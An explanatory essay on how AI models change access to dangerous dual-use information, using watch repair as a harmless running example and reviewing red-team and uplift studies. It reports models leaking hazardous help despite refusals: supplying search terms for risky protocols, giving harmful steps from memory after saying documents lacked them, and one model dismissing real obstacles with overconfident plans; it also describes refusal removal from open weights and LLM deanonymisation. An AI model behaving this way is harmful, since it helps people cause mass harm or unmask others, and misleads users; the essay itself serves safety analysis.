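# Dangerous information through an AI model: how access differs from books and the open web

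## Dangerous information and the ways people reach it

Much of the technical information that could help someone cause mass harm is already public in journals, textbooks, patents and government reports, most of them written for good reasons. Finding the right pieces and understanding them takes time, training and some luck. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a new way to reach this information. A model can combine fragments from many sources, explain them at the level of the person asking and answer follow-up questions. When a company runs the model on its own computers, it can also see each request and refuse it, whereas a publisher or bookseller can't control who reads a particular page.

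People disagree about how much AI models change access to dangerous information. Some see a model as a faster library. Others think it removes the main obstacle for people who would misuse the information, which was the difficulty of understanding it.

### Information hazards and dual-use information

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, but it covers a document still in a locked drawer because the document could get out.

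Information can be hazardous without risking a catastrophe. In one of Bostrom's examples, his father planned to watch the repeat of a game after work and avoided every news source that might give away the result. But Bostrom's grandfather had seen the game live and kept dropping hints, and the father guessed who had won without being told. Bostrom calls this a spoiler hazard. The information was true, and it was harmless to anyone who did not care about the suspense.

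Bostrom separates data hazards, such as a detailed blueprint, from idea hazards, where the idea alone is enough for a well-prepared person to work out the rest. He adds attention hazards, which explain how public information can still create risk. Someone who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods, so anyone who points to the few potent ones shortens the search, even if every fact was already in print. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to information. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues kinds of harm but does not estimate how common or serious they are.

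Dual-use information is information with both legitimate and harmful uses. The 2024 US policy on dual use research in biology (text hosted by the University of Illinois) defined it as legitimate research whose results, including knowledge, "can be utilized for benevolent or harmful purposes". Taken literally, that covers nearly everything. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, acknowledges this and focuses on information that someone could use to cause serious and widespread harm with little or no modification.

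The US government replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an announcement from the health department's preparedness office, the new policy bars federal money for the riskiest experiments but is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research. It therefore mainly affects whether the knowledge is produced, and has much less effect on who reads it afterwards.

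Physicists faced this problem long before these terms existed. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, heard that researchers in Europe had discovered uranium fission, the splitting of the atom's nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, it would start a chain reaction, which could be used in power stations or bombs. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February that colleagues in New York were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals, and promised a cable if they decided anything. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March it published the news that fission does release neutrons.

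Enrico Fermi, who led the work at Columbia University, then held that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because the number of neutrons per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction could run, was still unpublished. His friends cabled Paris on 31 March to ask for a delay. In their reply of 5 April, which survives in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, the French called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Joliot wrote later that month that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to take up the question. By Weart's account, physicists did eventually censor themselves fairly completely, but it took them more than another year.

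### Four routes to the same knowledge

Repairing a mechanical watch that went out of production decades ago is a harmless example. The know-how exists in an old service manual and a few scattered articles. Someone who wants it can look in books, search the open web, ask a hosted language model, or use an open-weight one. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every request passes through the provider. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

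| Route | Who holds the copy | Who sees the request | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library book | The library, and everyone else who has a copy | The librarian, if the reader borrows or asks | The library, for its own copy |
| Web search | The website | The search company, then the website | The search company can hide a result; the site's owner can take the page down |
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider | The provider, one request at a time |
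| Open-weight model | Everyone who has downloaded it | The person running it | Nobody, after the download |

Librarians have usually promised not to monitor what people read. The American Library Association's *Privacy*, a policy statement last amended in 2025, commits libraries to giving access to information without monitoring its use, and directs them to share records only in response to a proper court order or legal process. Forty-eight US states also protect library records by law. These protections make it very hard for others to see what someone has borrowed.

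Publishers mostly refuse dangerous information before it is printed, and they do so unevenly. Many journal editors check manuscripts for dual-use risk, but the World Health Organization (WHO), in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), describes these checks as voluntary and inconsistent, with no international standard. Withdrawal after publication is rare. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US government asked 335 libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies. The Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) reports that the office had sent libraries 230,019 titles since fiscal year 1995 and recalled 20, most commonly because a title was wrong or out of date. The official who requested the CD-ROM's destruction told the Los Angeles Times, for *Rising Fears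 That What We Do Know Can Hurt Us* (2001), that it was the first time in memory that security had been the reason for a recall. The government could recall the CD-ROM because books and discs in the federal depository library programme remain its property, and the request did not reach copies outside the programme.

On the web, one party hosts a page and another helps people find it. Google says it can keep a page out of its search results but cannot remove it from the site that hosts it (*Content removal options outside of Google Search*). It also demotes whole sites after many valid complaints (*When (and why) we remove content from Google search results*). These measures make a page harder to find, but anyone with the address can still open it.

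Search and hosted models are also merging. Google's AI Mode, which answers in conversation instead of listing links, passed a billion monthly users within a year of its US launch, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026). The average question there is three times as long as an ordinary search, which gives the provider more information about the user. For example, someone who writes three sentences about a seized movement and a missing spring reveals what they have, what they lack and what they are trying to do, while a search for "1950s watch manual" reveals little of this.

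### How a model comes to hold technical knowledge

A language model starts as a network of parameters with no knowledge in it. Developers train it to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) describes how a model, in learning to predict technical text well, ends up encoding much of what the text is about, including specialist knowledge of medicine, chemistry and software. Larger models memorise more of it.

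The finished model stores what it learned from a watch manual across parameters that also encode what it learned from repair forums, physics textbooks and everything else. It does not keep the manual as a separate document. This lets it explain a step in other words or apply it to a watch that no manual describes. It also means that a developer cannot simply find the manual inside the model and delete it, and that the model can produce a fluent instruction that is wrong.

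Many models also have search tools. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model receives the text of those pages along with the user's question. It can then use a document published yesterday, or one too obscure for it to have learned much about in training.

Millière attributes the dual-use concern to a model's combined ability to retrieve knowledge, explain it and apply it to details the user supplies. He cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4, its 2023 model, could accurately provide public but hard-to-find information in risky fields.

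### What safeguards are

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A model that has only been trained to predict the next word has none, so it will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one.

Developers add refusals through further training. They first show the model many examples of requests with suitable responses. Then, in the most common method, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. The resulting model declines many harmful requests. Millière grants that such training makes models much less likely to misbehave in ordinary use, but argues that the refusals are shallow. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a clever prompt can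 make these aims conflict so that the model stops refusing. He thinks newer models that reason step by step have the same weakness.

A model's refusal is also weak evidence that it lacks the information. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The knowledge stays in the model, and only the conditions for reaching it change. The provider's software writes the marker in a place that a user's message cannot reach, and the model still refuses if a user pastes the marker into a prompt. The paper acknowledges that someone who gets around the marker can reach all of the hazardous knowledge, and it recommends the method as one of several safeguards.

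Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. One checks the request before the model answers, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Filters can catch what the model's trained refusals miss, but they also block some students and doctors who have good reasons to ask. Providers can also monitor many requests from the same account and suspend it if necessary, because a series of questions can be concerning even when each one looks innocent.

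Filters and monitoring run on the provider's computers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, which they can remove. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, before release, the developers of this Swiss open model tested copies with the refusals removed alongside the normal versions. Neither kind gave useful dual-use information in the cases tried. If a copy without refusals still cannot help, the most likely reason is that it never learned the material, which a quick edit cannot change. But the finding covers only the cases tested, and a user can train an open model on new text.

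### Three questions

*No More, No Less* (2026) argues that digesting scattered information changes its accessibility, meaning the time, money, skill and luck a given person needs to turn it into something usable. The paper accepts that the dangerous information exists elsewhere, but argues that the risk lies in easy step-by-step explanation, which removes the need for an education. It offers no measurement to support this, and its further claim that such information was "highly safeguarded" before language models fits badly with 20 recalls in 230,019 titles. Much of the information was public but protected by practical obscurity, because it was laborious to collect. The RAND paper describes a terrorist group that began a biological weapons programme in 2001 from ordinary scientific journals. The mass attack it planned never happened. Reading was enough for the group to start, but the case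 leaves open whether better explanation would have taken it any further.

A digital artefact seems easier to control than print in some forms and harder in others. A provider can change a hosted model for every user in an afternoon, whereas the Printing Office had to write to 335 libraries and rely on them to comply. A downloaded model is harder to control than a book because copying it costs almost nothing and no one keeps a list of who has it.

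*No More, No Less* observes that large AI firms give every user the same underlying model, so a toxicologist and a teenager start with the same access. The alternative, licensed access, would require an access tier, which is a set of answers open only to people who have passed a stated check. Someone would have to decide what the check is, who runs it and what happens to the people it wrongly turns away.

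Most of the evidence on this comes from biology, because researchers there have run controlled studies of uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than similar people can without one. But biology depends heavily on laboratory skill that is hard to put in writing, so the results may not apply well to fields where written instructions provide most of what a person needs.

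## Public, findable, usable: what accessibility means

How much someone gains from clearer instructions depends on what was stopping them before. They may not know the information exists, they may have the right document but be unable to follow it, or they may understand it but lack the manual skill to carry it out. The information is "public" for all of these people, but clearer instructions would help only some of them.

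### A cost to a particular person

The accessibility of a document depends on the effort needed to use it, which can be far greater for one person than for another. A retired watchmaker can read a 1950s service sheet in ten minutes, while a beginner may need several weekends with it. Some public information takes considerable effort for anyone to access. Wilson observed in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977) that a century-old discovery can count as public knowledge although nobody now living has read the records that preserve it.

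Privacy scholars Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, call online information obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, access without a barrier such as a password, a link to an identifiable person, and enough clarity for an outsider to understand it. They see obscurity as a matter of degree and complain that American courts tend to treat anything without a password as fully public.

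That list suits gossip and photographs, where seeing the page can be enough to cause harm. A list for technical information needs more stages because the reader still has to use it. They have to learn that the information exists, find it, understand it, tell good sources from bad, assemble the pieces, adapt them to their case and put them into practice.

Suppose someone inherits a 1950s watch that no longer runs. The name on the dial may be little help, because many brands bought their movements, the mechanisms inside, from specialist suppliers. The owner has to learn that the movement has its own model number, usually on a plate inside the case, and that the supplier printed service sheets for it. Until then, they have no reason to look for one. Searching for the brand mostly brings up watches for sale, but with the model number, finding a scanned sheet on a collector's website may take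 five minutes.

Next, the owner has to understand the sheet, which was written for trained watchmakers. It would include the step of letting down the mainspring without explaining that this means releasing its tension slowly, or that releasing it all at once can break other parts. Then the owner has to judge sources. One person on a forum recommends a household spray lubricant, and another warns that it will gum up the movement. The warning is right, but both people sound equally sure, so a beginner has little basis for choosing between them.

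No single source covers the whole repair, so the owner also has to assemble the instructions: the order of work from the service sheet, the spring's dimensions from a parts catalogue, and the modern replacements for discontinued oils from a more recent article. If nobody sells the exact spring any more, the owner must then adapt the instructions by choosing the nearest substitute in width, thickness and length, and working out how much difference the watch will tolerate. Carrying out the repair includes lifting out a wheel attached to a spring thinner than a human hair. Much of the knowledge this work requires is tacit and comes from practice.

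People don't always know which stage they failed at. Someone who can't find the service sheet knows that they haven't found it, but someone who trusted the wrong forum post only finds out weeks later, when the watch stops again. Someone who never learned that service sheets exist may conclude that the watch can't be repaired.

Even the stages that look like clerical work can take skill. Lynn Peterson, who searched American public records for a living, told the interviewer for LLRX's *Super Searchers Go To the Source* (2002) that people could learn the craft only through experience. She learned it from a private investigator who took her to the courthouse and showed her how to do each search.

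### Four older ideas about collections

Long before language models existed, lawyers, intelligence officials and librarians noticed that gathering scattered information can change what people can do with it. They arrived at four ideas that are easy to confuse.

Practical obscurity, the protection that public information gets from being hard to collect, became a prominent legal idea through a dispute over one man's criminal record. In 1978 a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, asked the FBI for records on four members of the Medico family, whose company a state crime commission had described as dominated by organised-crime figures. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects had died, but refused to release Charles Medico's rap sheet, the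 summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. The requesters then narrowed their request to matters of public record and argued that he had little privacy left in them.

In the Supreme Court oral argument in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1988), the government's lawyer answered that hardly anyone could have found the records, because local police records were generally not indexed by name. They were mostly running logs, useful only to someone who already knew the exact date to look up. One justice said Congress's view of records that nobody keeps by name seemed to be that "nobody can find it."

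All nine justices sided with the FBI in 1989. Justice Stevens's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, described a "vast difference" between records that might be found through a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations and a computerised summary held in one place. Two justices objected to the blanket rule he based on that difference. One of them, Justice Blackmun, asked what would happen if a rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had recently been convicted of tax fraud.

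Every fact in the rap sheet was already in the underlying records. The FBI had only removed the labour of collecting them, and the court treated that labour as a protection worth keeping. Other courts have followed this reasoning. Hartzog and Stutzman describe a 2009 New Jersey case in which a company requested a county's property records in bulk to build a searchable database. The state's supreme court ordered the removal of social security numbers first, although anyone could already read them in the clerk's office.

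Protecting practical obscurity can make public records less open. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the 1989 case, later objected that federal judges were exploring the same reasoning to keep parts of court files offline, even though anyone could read them at the courthouse. The idea may also be out of date. Hartzog and Stutzman cite several scholars who thought the internet and search engines had already ended practical obscurity. Most pseudonymous accounts survived search engines, though, because unmasking one still took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents search the web to identify 338 Hacker News users from descriptions with names and direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 226, and about nine in ten of the names they gave were right. Each attempt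 cost between one and four dollars. These users had originally linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than people trying to hide.

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows classification by compilation: US officials can classify a set of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that qualifies for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. The order still sets the rules, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification.

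A 1978 court case shows that a list of unclassified titles can be sensitive largely because of its order. Someone had requested the titles of National Security Council studies. The council had listed them by date and refused to release the list, arguing that a foreign analyst could see which issues worried the president and when. The judge agreed, but left the requester free to ask again for any document that gave the titles in a scrambled order.

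*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article for classification specialists, argues against classifying most compilations of unclassified items, because a foreign government can obtain the items and make the same list. The chapter relies on what it calls the keystone principle, that officials must not divide a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. If a set of unclassified pieces reveals a secret, officials have therefore misjudged at least one piece. The chapter also mentions a hypothetical in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, should be classified.

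The chapter also argues that releasing any number of unclassified items does no damage, because releasing each one does none. This holds only if harm accumulates item by item, but two halves of a torn map can be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. The chapter's better answer is that officials should judge each item as if its reader were an expert who already knew everything unclassified on the subject. By that standard, the second half of the map is dangerous once the first is public, and officials can withhold it. But this requires someone to control the release of the pieces, and nobody has that control over decades of journals from many countries. The executive order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it gives officials no power to classify a summary that a private person or a language model compiles from the open literature.

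The same chapter considers whether the labour of compiling information could justify secrecy by itself, since an enemy would have to do the same work. It sets "substantial" effort at 15 person-years, a figure drawn from decisions about what to declassify from the Manhattan Project, but rejects the argument because clerical work adds no expert knowledge. Three years earlier, the Supreme Court had given clerical work much more weight. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different people. A foreign intelligence service can pay a roomful of clerks, but a nosy employer or landlord usually can't, so obscurity may protect information from them even when it gives no protection against the service.

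The mosaic theory is the broad claim that insignificant pieces of information can become significant when combined. A US appeals court wrote in 1978 that modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. In secrecy law, agencies usually use the theory to justify withholding a single harmless-looking item, because somebody else may hold the pieces that would give it meaning. Classification by compilation instead restricts the collection and leaves the separate items open.

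Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts this as a fact about the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, reaches a similar view from the case law. He calls the theory essentially valid, but finds that US agencies pressed it more aggressively after the September 11 attacks, in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited abuse and overbreadth. Judges have difficulty testing these claims because an agency has to show only that an enemy might hold the other pieces, and almost any document could be the missing piece of something. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

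Pozen's criticism applies outside the courts too. Anyone who says an AI model is dangerous because it could combine harmless facts should be able to name the kind of combination, the kind of person who lacks it and the stage at which that person is stuck. Otherwise the claim is as hard to test as the ones he criticized.

In library science, undiscovered public knowledge is something that nobody knows until published pieces are combined. The information scientist Don Swanson gave the best-known example in *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). Raynaud's syndrome makes blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. Some researchers had found that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick, and others, working on diet, had found that fish oil made blood thinner. Together, their papers suggested that fish oil might help, but the two groups did not cite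 each other. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes Swanson's subject as literatures that are connected logically but not bibliographically.

Besides undrawn conclusions of this sort, *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists published refutations that nobody has connected to the hypothesis they refute, and weak pieces of evidence that become persuasive together. Somebody still has to check the result. Swanson's reading produced a hypothesis about fish oil, which doctors would need a trial to test.

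A clerk somewhere could have looked up each entry in Charles Medico's record, and the FBI had the full record. Nobody had the fish oil hypothesis until Swanson put the papers together. Both kinds of combining could matter for dangerous information, but they need different evidence. If a model gathers a known watch repair from five sources, it has reduced practical obscurity, but that is weak evidence that it can do the harder task of working out a repair no watchmaker has ever described, which is closer to what Swanson did.

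### Multiplying the stages

A simple model shows how the stages interact. Each stage gets a number between 0 and 1, the chance that a person who has reached that stage gets through it. The chance of finishing is the product of all of them:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

To keep the arithmetic short, we count learning that the information exists as part of finding it, which leaves six stages. Finding, understanding, judging and assembling mostly involve text, while adapting and carrying out are largely hands-on work. The numbers in this table are invented.

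| Invented case | Each text stage | Each hands-on stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate hands-on work, no help | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| The same work, with help on the text | 0.9 | 0.5 | 16.4% |
| Very hard hands-on work, no help | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.016% |
| The same work, with help on the text | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.16% |

A person with an even chance at each of six stages finishes about one time in 64. Raising the chance at each of the four text stages from 0.5 to 0.9 makes success about 10.5 times as likely, because each stage contributes a factor of 1.8. That ratio stays the same however hard the hands-on stages are, but if they are very hard, the chance of success rises only from about 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 610.

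"Ten times more likely" therefore doesn't fully describe uplift without the starting chance. The help adds almost 15 successes per hundred attempts in the easier case, but about 15 per ten thousand in the harder one. A trial that stops after a written test also measures only the text stages.

Lermen and colleagues measured a process with stages, though a much shorter one. For a larger experiment, they built a pipeline in which a model extracts clues from someone's posts, a search step finds similar profiles, and a reasoning model picks the best match from a shortlist. They set it to guess only when it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time. With the search step alone, it matched 4.4% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. Adding the reasoning step raised that to 45.1%, about a tenfold gain from improving one stage.

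The pipeline did far worse at a harder task, linking two sets of posts by the same person across film discussions on Reddit. At that level of confidence, an older method without a language model found none of the matches, and the full pipeline found only 2.8%. Unmasking an account also requires no physical work. The person loses their anonymity once the model has the right name, whereas someone with perfect instructions for fixing a watch still has to fix it. These results are good evidence that models can do the text stages cheaply, but weak evidence about tasks where most of the difficulty is physical.

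### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula is exact for one person if each number is the chance of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones. Multiplying a group's average pass rates can give the wrong answer, because people who are good at one stage are often good at the others. A trained watchmaker, for example, can find the sheet, understand it and work with steady hands.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a group are experts with a 0.9 chance at every stage and half are novices with a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, so the simple model predicts 1.6% success. The actual rate is 26.6%, because more than half of the experts finish and almost no novices do. If everyone then has a 0.9 chance at the four text stages, overall success rises only to 26.9%, since the experts already had that chance. The novices' success rate rises from one in a million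 to about one in 150. The overall rate hides this 6,561-fold gain, but it would also be wrong to apply that gain to the whole group. Any estimate of what a model adds therefore has to specify whose chances it describes.

People can also retry, which in this example raises the chance of success more than better instructions do. If a hands-on stage succeeds one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success in ten separate attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With ten attempts at each of the two hands-on stages in the hard case, overall success rises from 0.016% to 1.0% without help on the text, and from 0.16% to 10.6% with it.

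A person with a 50% chance of understanding a manual on each of ten independent attempts will understand it 99.9% of the time. If the same is true of all four text stages, the person will almost certainly pass them without help. A model can then hardly improve the odds, but it can still save the months those attempts would have taken. This is a good reason to think of accessibility in terms of the time and effort required, since a success rate alone would not distinguish someone who needed an afternoon from someone who needed a year.

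Retrying helps only when a failure does little damage and the person can tell that something went wrong. A beginner who misreads a page can read it again, but one who breaks a part that is no longer made may not get a second attempt. Attempts also aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands a diagram will often misunderstand it the same way the next day. In that case, help from a person who can spot the mistake is more useful than many further attempts.

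Many people can hire that person. Peterson's clients paid her to search records that they could legally have searched themselves. *Commercial Public Records*, an early-2000s comparison of paid databases for reporters, listed one service at 25 cents a search and another at $10 to $17 a report. At those prices, the practical obscurity of many American records was already cheap to overcome decades before language models. The watch owner can pay a watchmaker, who replaces nearly all the stages. So a model should sometimes be compared with hiring a professional, and the gain will be largest for people who could not afford one.

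Hiring an expert is harder for someone who wants to cause harm. The expert may ask what the work is for, refuse it or call the police, and each extra person who knows about a plan could reveal it. Some stages of a plan therefore remain difficult even for a criminal with money. Advice from a source that asks no questions could be more useful to that criminal than to someone repairing a watch, who can ask anyone for help.

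The formula also covers only people who have already decided to try. Stanford CIS (2013), discussing online obscurity, accepts that determined people with the right tools can always get through, but adds that the effort deters the less committed. The expected number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by their average chance of success. If repairing a watch looks like a weekend's work instead of a year's, more owners will try, and the number of repaired watches can rise even if each owner's chance stays the same. The newcomers may also be less skilled or less persistent than those willing to spend a year, which would lower the average success rate while the total went up.

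## What a model does to scattered technical information

Someone who asks a language model about a stopped 1950s watch can get eight kinds of help. People could already get most of them from a book, a search engine, a forum or a teacher, but rarely all from one source, within minutes and at almost no cost.

| What the model does | Stage it makes cheaper | Nearest older help |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts without opening a source | Learning that the information exists; finding it | An expert's memory |
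| Searches and selects pages | Finding; judging | A librarian or paid researcher |
| Combines several documents | Assembling | A textbook author |
| Rewrites for the reader's level and language | Understanding | A teacher or translator |
| Puts the work into ordered steps | Assembling; carrying out | A workshop manual |
| Answers follow-up questions | Understanding; adapting | A tutor |
| Diagnoses what went wrong | Adapting; carrying out | An experienced colleague |
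| Does computer-based steps, as an agent | Any stage that needs only a computer | A hired assistant |

An agent is a model that uses software and works through many steps without a person directing each one.

### From recall to agents

A model's recall helps most when the owner doesn't know what to look for. A search engine and a book's index depend on the reader knowing roughly the right words, so neither is much use to someone who has never heard that a watch's movement has its own model number. The owner can describe the watch to a model in ordinary language and learn from the first reply that the number exists and where to find it. Collectors on a forum would explain the same thing, but their reply might take a day.

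Rare details are harder for a model to recall. Thousands of pages explain what a watch's mainspring does, but the exact thickness of the spring in one discontinued movement may appear on only two or three. A model that learned little from those pages can still produce a number that looks as precise as the correct one.

With a search tool, the model can open the parts catalogue and read the figure instead. A search engine traditionally gives the owner a list of pages to read, whereas the model reads the pages and chooses which to use. It therefore also does some of the judging for the owner, such as weighing the forum argument about household spray lubricant.

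Much of a model's help can come from supplying the right vocabulary. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had three biologists spend about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models avoided giving explicit protocols for risky work but supplied search terms for finding existing ones and advice on adapting them. A user who is refused a written procedure may therefore still end up much closer to finding one.

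A model can save the reader the work of combining documents. For the watch, it can merge the service sheet, the parts catalogue and the article on oils into one set of instructions. A good textbook does this too, but only if one exists on the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a larger exercise of this kind. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three.

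The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though no team tried it without one. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed.

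A model can make the same material usable by more people by rewriting it. It can translate a service sheet from French and explain terms the sheet doesn't define, such as "letting down" the mainspring. A book has to be written for one kind of reader. A good human tutor can adjust to anyone, but tutors charge by the hour and usually teach in one or two languages.

Ordered steps help because many technical documents are written for readers who already know the order. Anyone taking apart a mechanical watch has to let down the mainspring before removing the pallet fork, the small lever that holds back the gears, or the gears can spin out of control and break. A sheet for professionals may omit this step as obvious. A numbered list makes the order plain, but if it also omits the step, it still looks complete. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*,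 ran focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. Participants thought lists in medical answers implied that nothing was missing and that the most important item came first, even when neither was true.

The biggest difference between a model and a book is that a model can answer follow-up questions, but the person has to know what to ask. When Anthropic asked its own science fellows to attempt a misuse exercise with its model, they found that they had to rely on their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers, and their plans still had significant gaps. A model also usually waits for a question, whereas a human tutor can watch a student and interrupt before a mistake.

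Diagnosis makes further attempts more useful. Suppose the watch runs again but gains twenty minutes a day. Magnetism or stray oil may have made the coils of the balance spring stick together. A repair book may list both causes, but the owner has to work out which one applies. A model can ask whether the watch has been near a loudspeaker and suggest a check for each cause. Forum members may have seen the same fault many times, but they need a good description and some patience. A watchmaker can pick up the watch and feel that a wheel is binding, which a model working from a photograph can't do.

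In all these cases a person still does the work, with better information, but an agent can do some of it. For the watch, it could search dealers' stock, compare the dimensions of every available spring and fill in the order form, though the owner would still have to fit the spring by hand. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 three computer-based biology tasks, one of which was to write a program for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. The model outperformed the median human expert, although it sometimes made simple mistakes such as indenting its code wrongly. In a laboratory that already has such a robot, a working program also replaces some of the manual work.

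### When a model has documents to read

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model receives documents along with a question. This usually makes its answers more accurate, but it can also make them more harmful. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) investigated why. They used a model to write harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles, then tested five other models, all small and open-weight, on 346 of these questions, which covered 20 kinds of harm.

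Each model answered under four conditions: with no documents, with a set that included the article containing the answer, with a set on the same topic without the answer, and with a set of unrelated harmless articles. This table shows the percentage of harmful questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
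| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

When the documents contained the answer, the models answered correctly roughly three to six times as often as they did without documents. The researchers also ran three automated classifiers on each response and counted it as harmful if at least two classified it that way. By this measure, all five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer.

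An earlier study, by An and colleagues in 2025, found that even safe documents could make a model's answers more harmful. The new results count against one explanation, that a long prompt of any kind weakens the model's training to refuse, because unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour in every model. Another explanation was that documents on a dangerous topic lead the model to use harmful information it had already learned. This happened clearly in one model, Qwen, which refused one question outright when it had no documents. Given related documents, it stated that they didn't contain the answer and then gave harmful steps from memory.

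Harm was low with unrelated documents, but in many of those responses the model declined only because it couldn't find the information. In one case, Phi-4 replied that its documents were about gardening. A model that declines for this reason may well answer once someone gives it the right article.

The researchers expected the models that read ordinary documents best to also give the most harmful answers. They found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.70, and suggested that more capable models may have better safeguards. But with only five models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in five.

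The same study shows that small models, at least, still need someone or something to find the right documents for them. On a separate set of 1,000 harmless questions, the models scored between 4% and 10% with no documents and between 82% and 92% when given the evidence. Scores fell to between 20% and 33% when the researchers added distracting documents and limited the useful ones.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the models the documents directly, so they didn't test whether the models could find them. They also left out the filters a company would normally add, and they tested no commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms. Every answer was already on Wikipedia, so their benchmark measures how readily a model passes on a public article. A reader who found the article could have learned the same thing without a model.

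### Errors, and who notices them

A wrong answer from a model is often as fluent as a right one. Anthropic's expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic first plans and told users that practical obstacles weren't a problem, but readily changed a plan when someone challenged it. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures were guesses. People who didn't know how to challenge the model caught fewer of these errors and carried them into the next step. Anthropic adds that the problem may be worse in the version it gave the testers, which it had trained without refusals.

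A simple calculation shows why this matters so much for a beginner. Let e be the chance that a step contains a serious error and d the chance that the user catches it. If the errors are independent, the chance that none survives a procedure of n steps is:

P = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

Imagine a model writes a 20-step procedure with a 5% chance of error at each step, a rate invented for illustration. An expert who catches 90% of the errors has about a 90% chance of ending up with a sound procedure, while a novice who catches 10% has about a 40% chance. If a better model halves the error rate, the expert's chance rises to about 95% and the novice's to about 63%. More accurate models therefore help novices most, because novices catch the fewest errors themselves.

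Errors in a model's answers can protect the public when a user is planning harm, but this protection is unlikely to last because developers are trying to fix those errors for other users.

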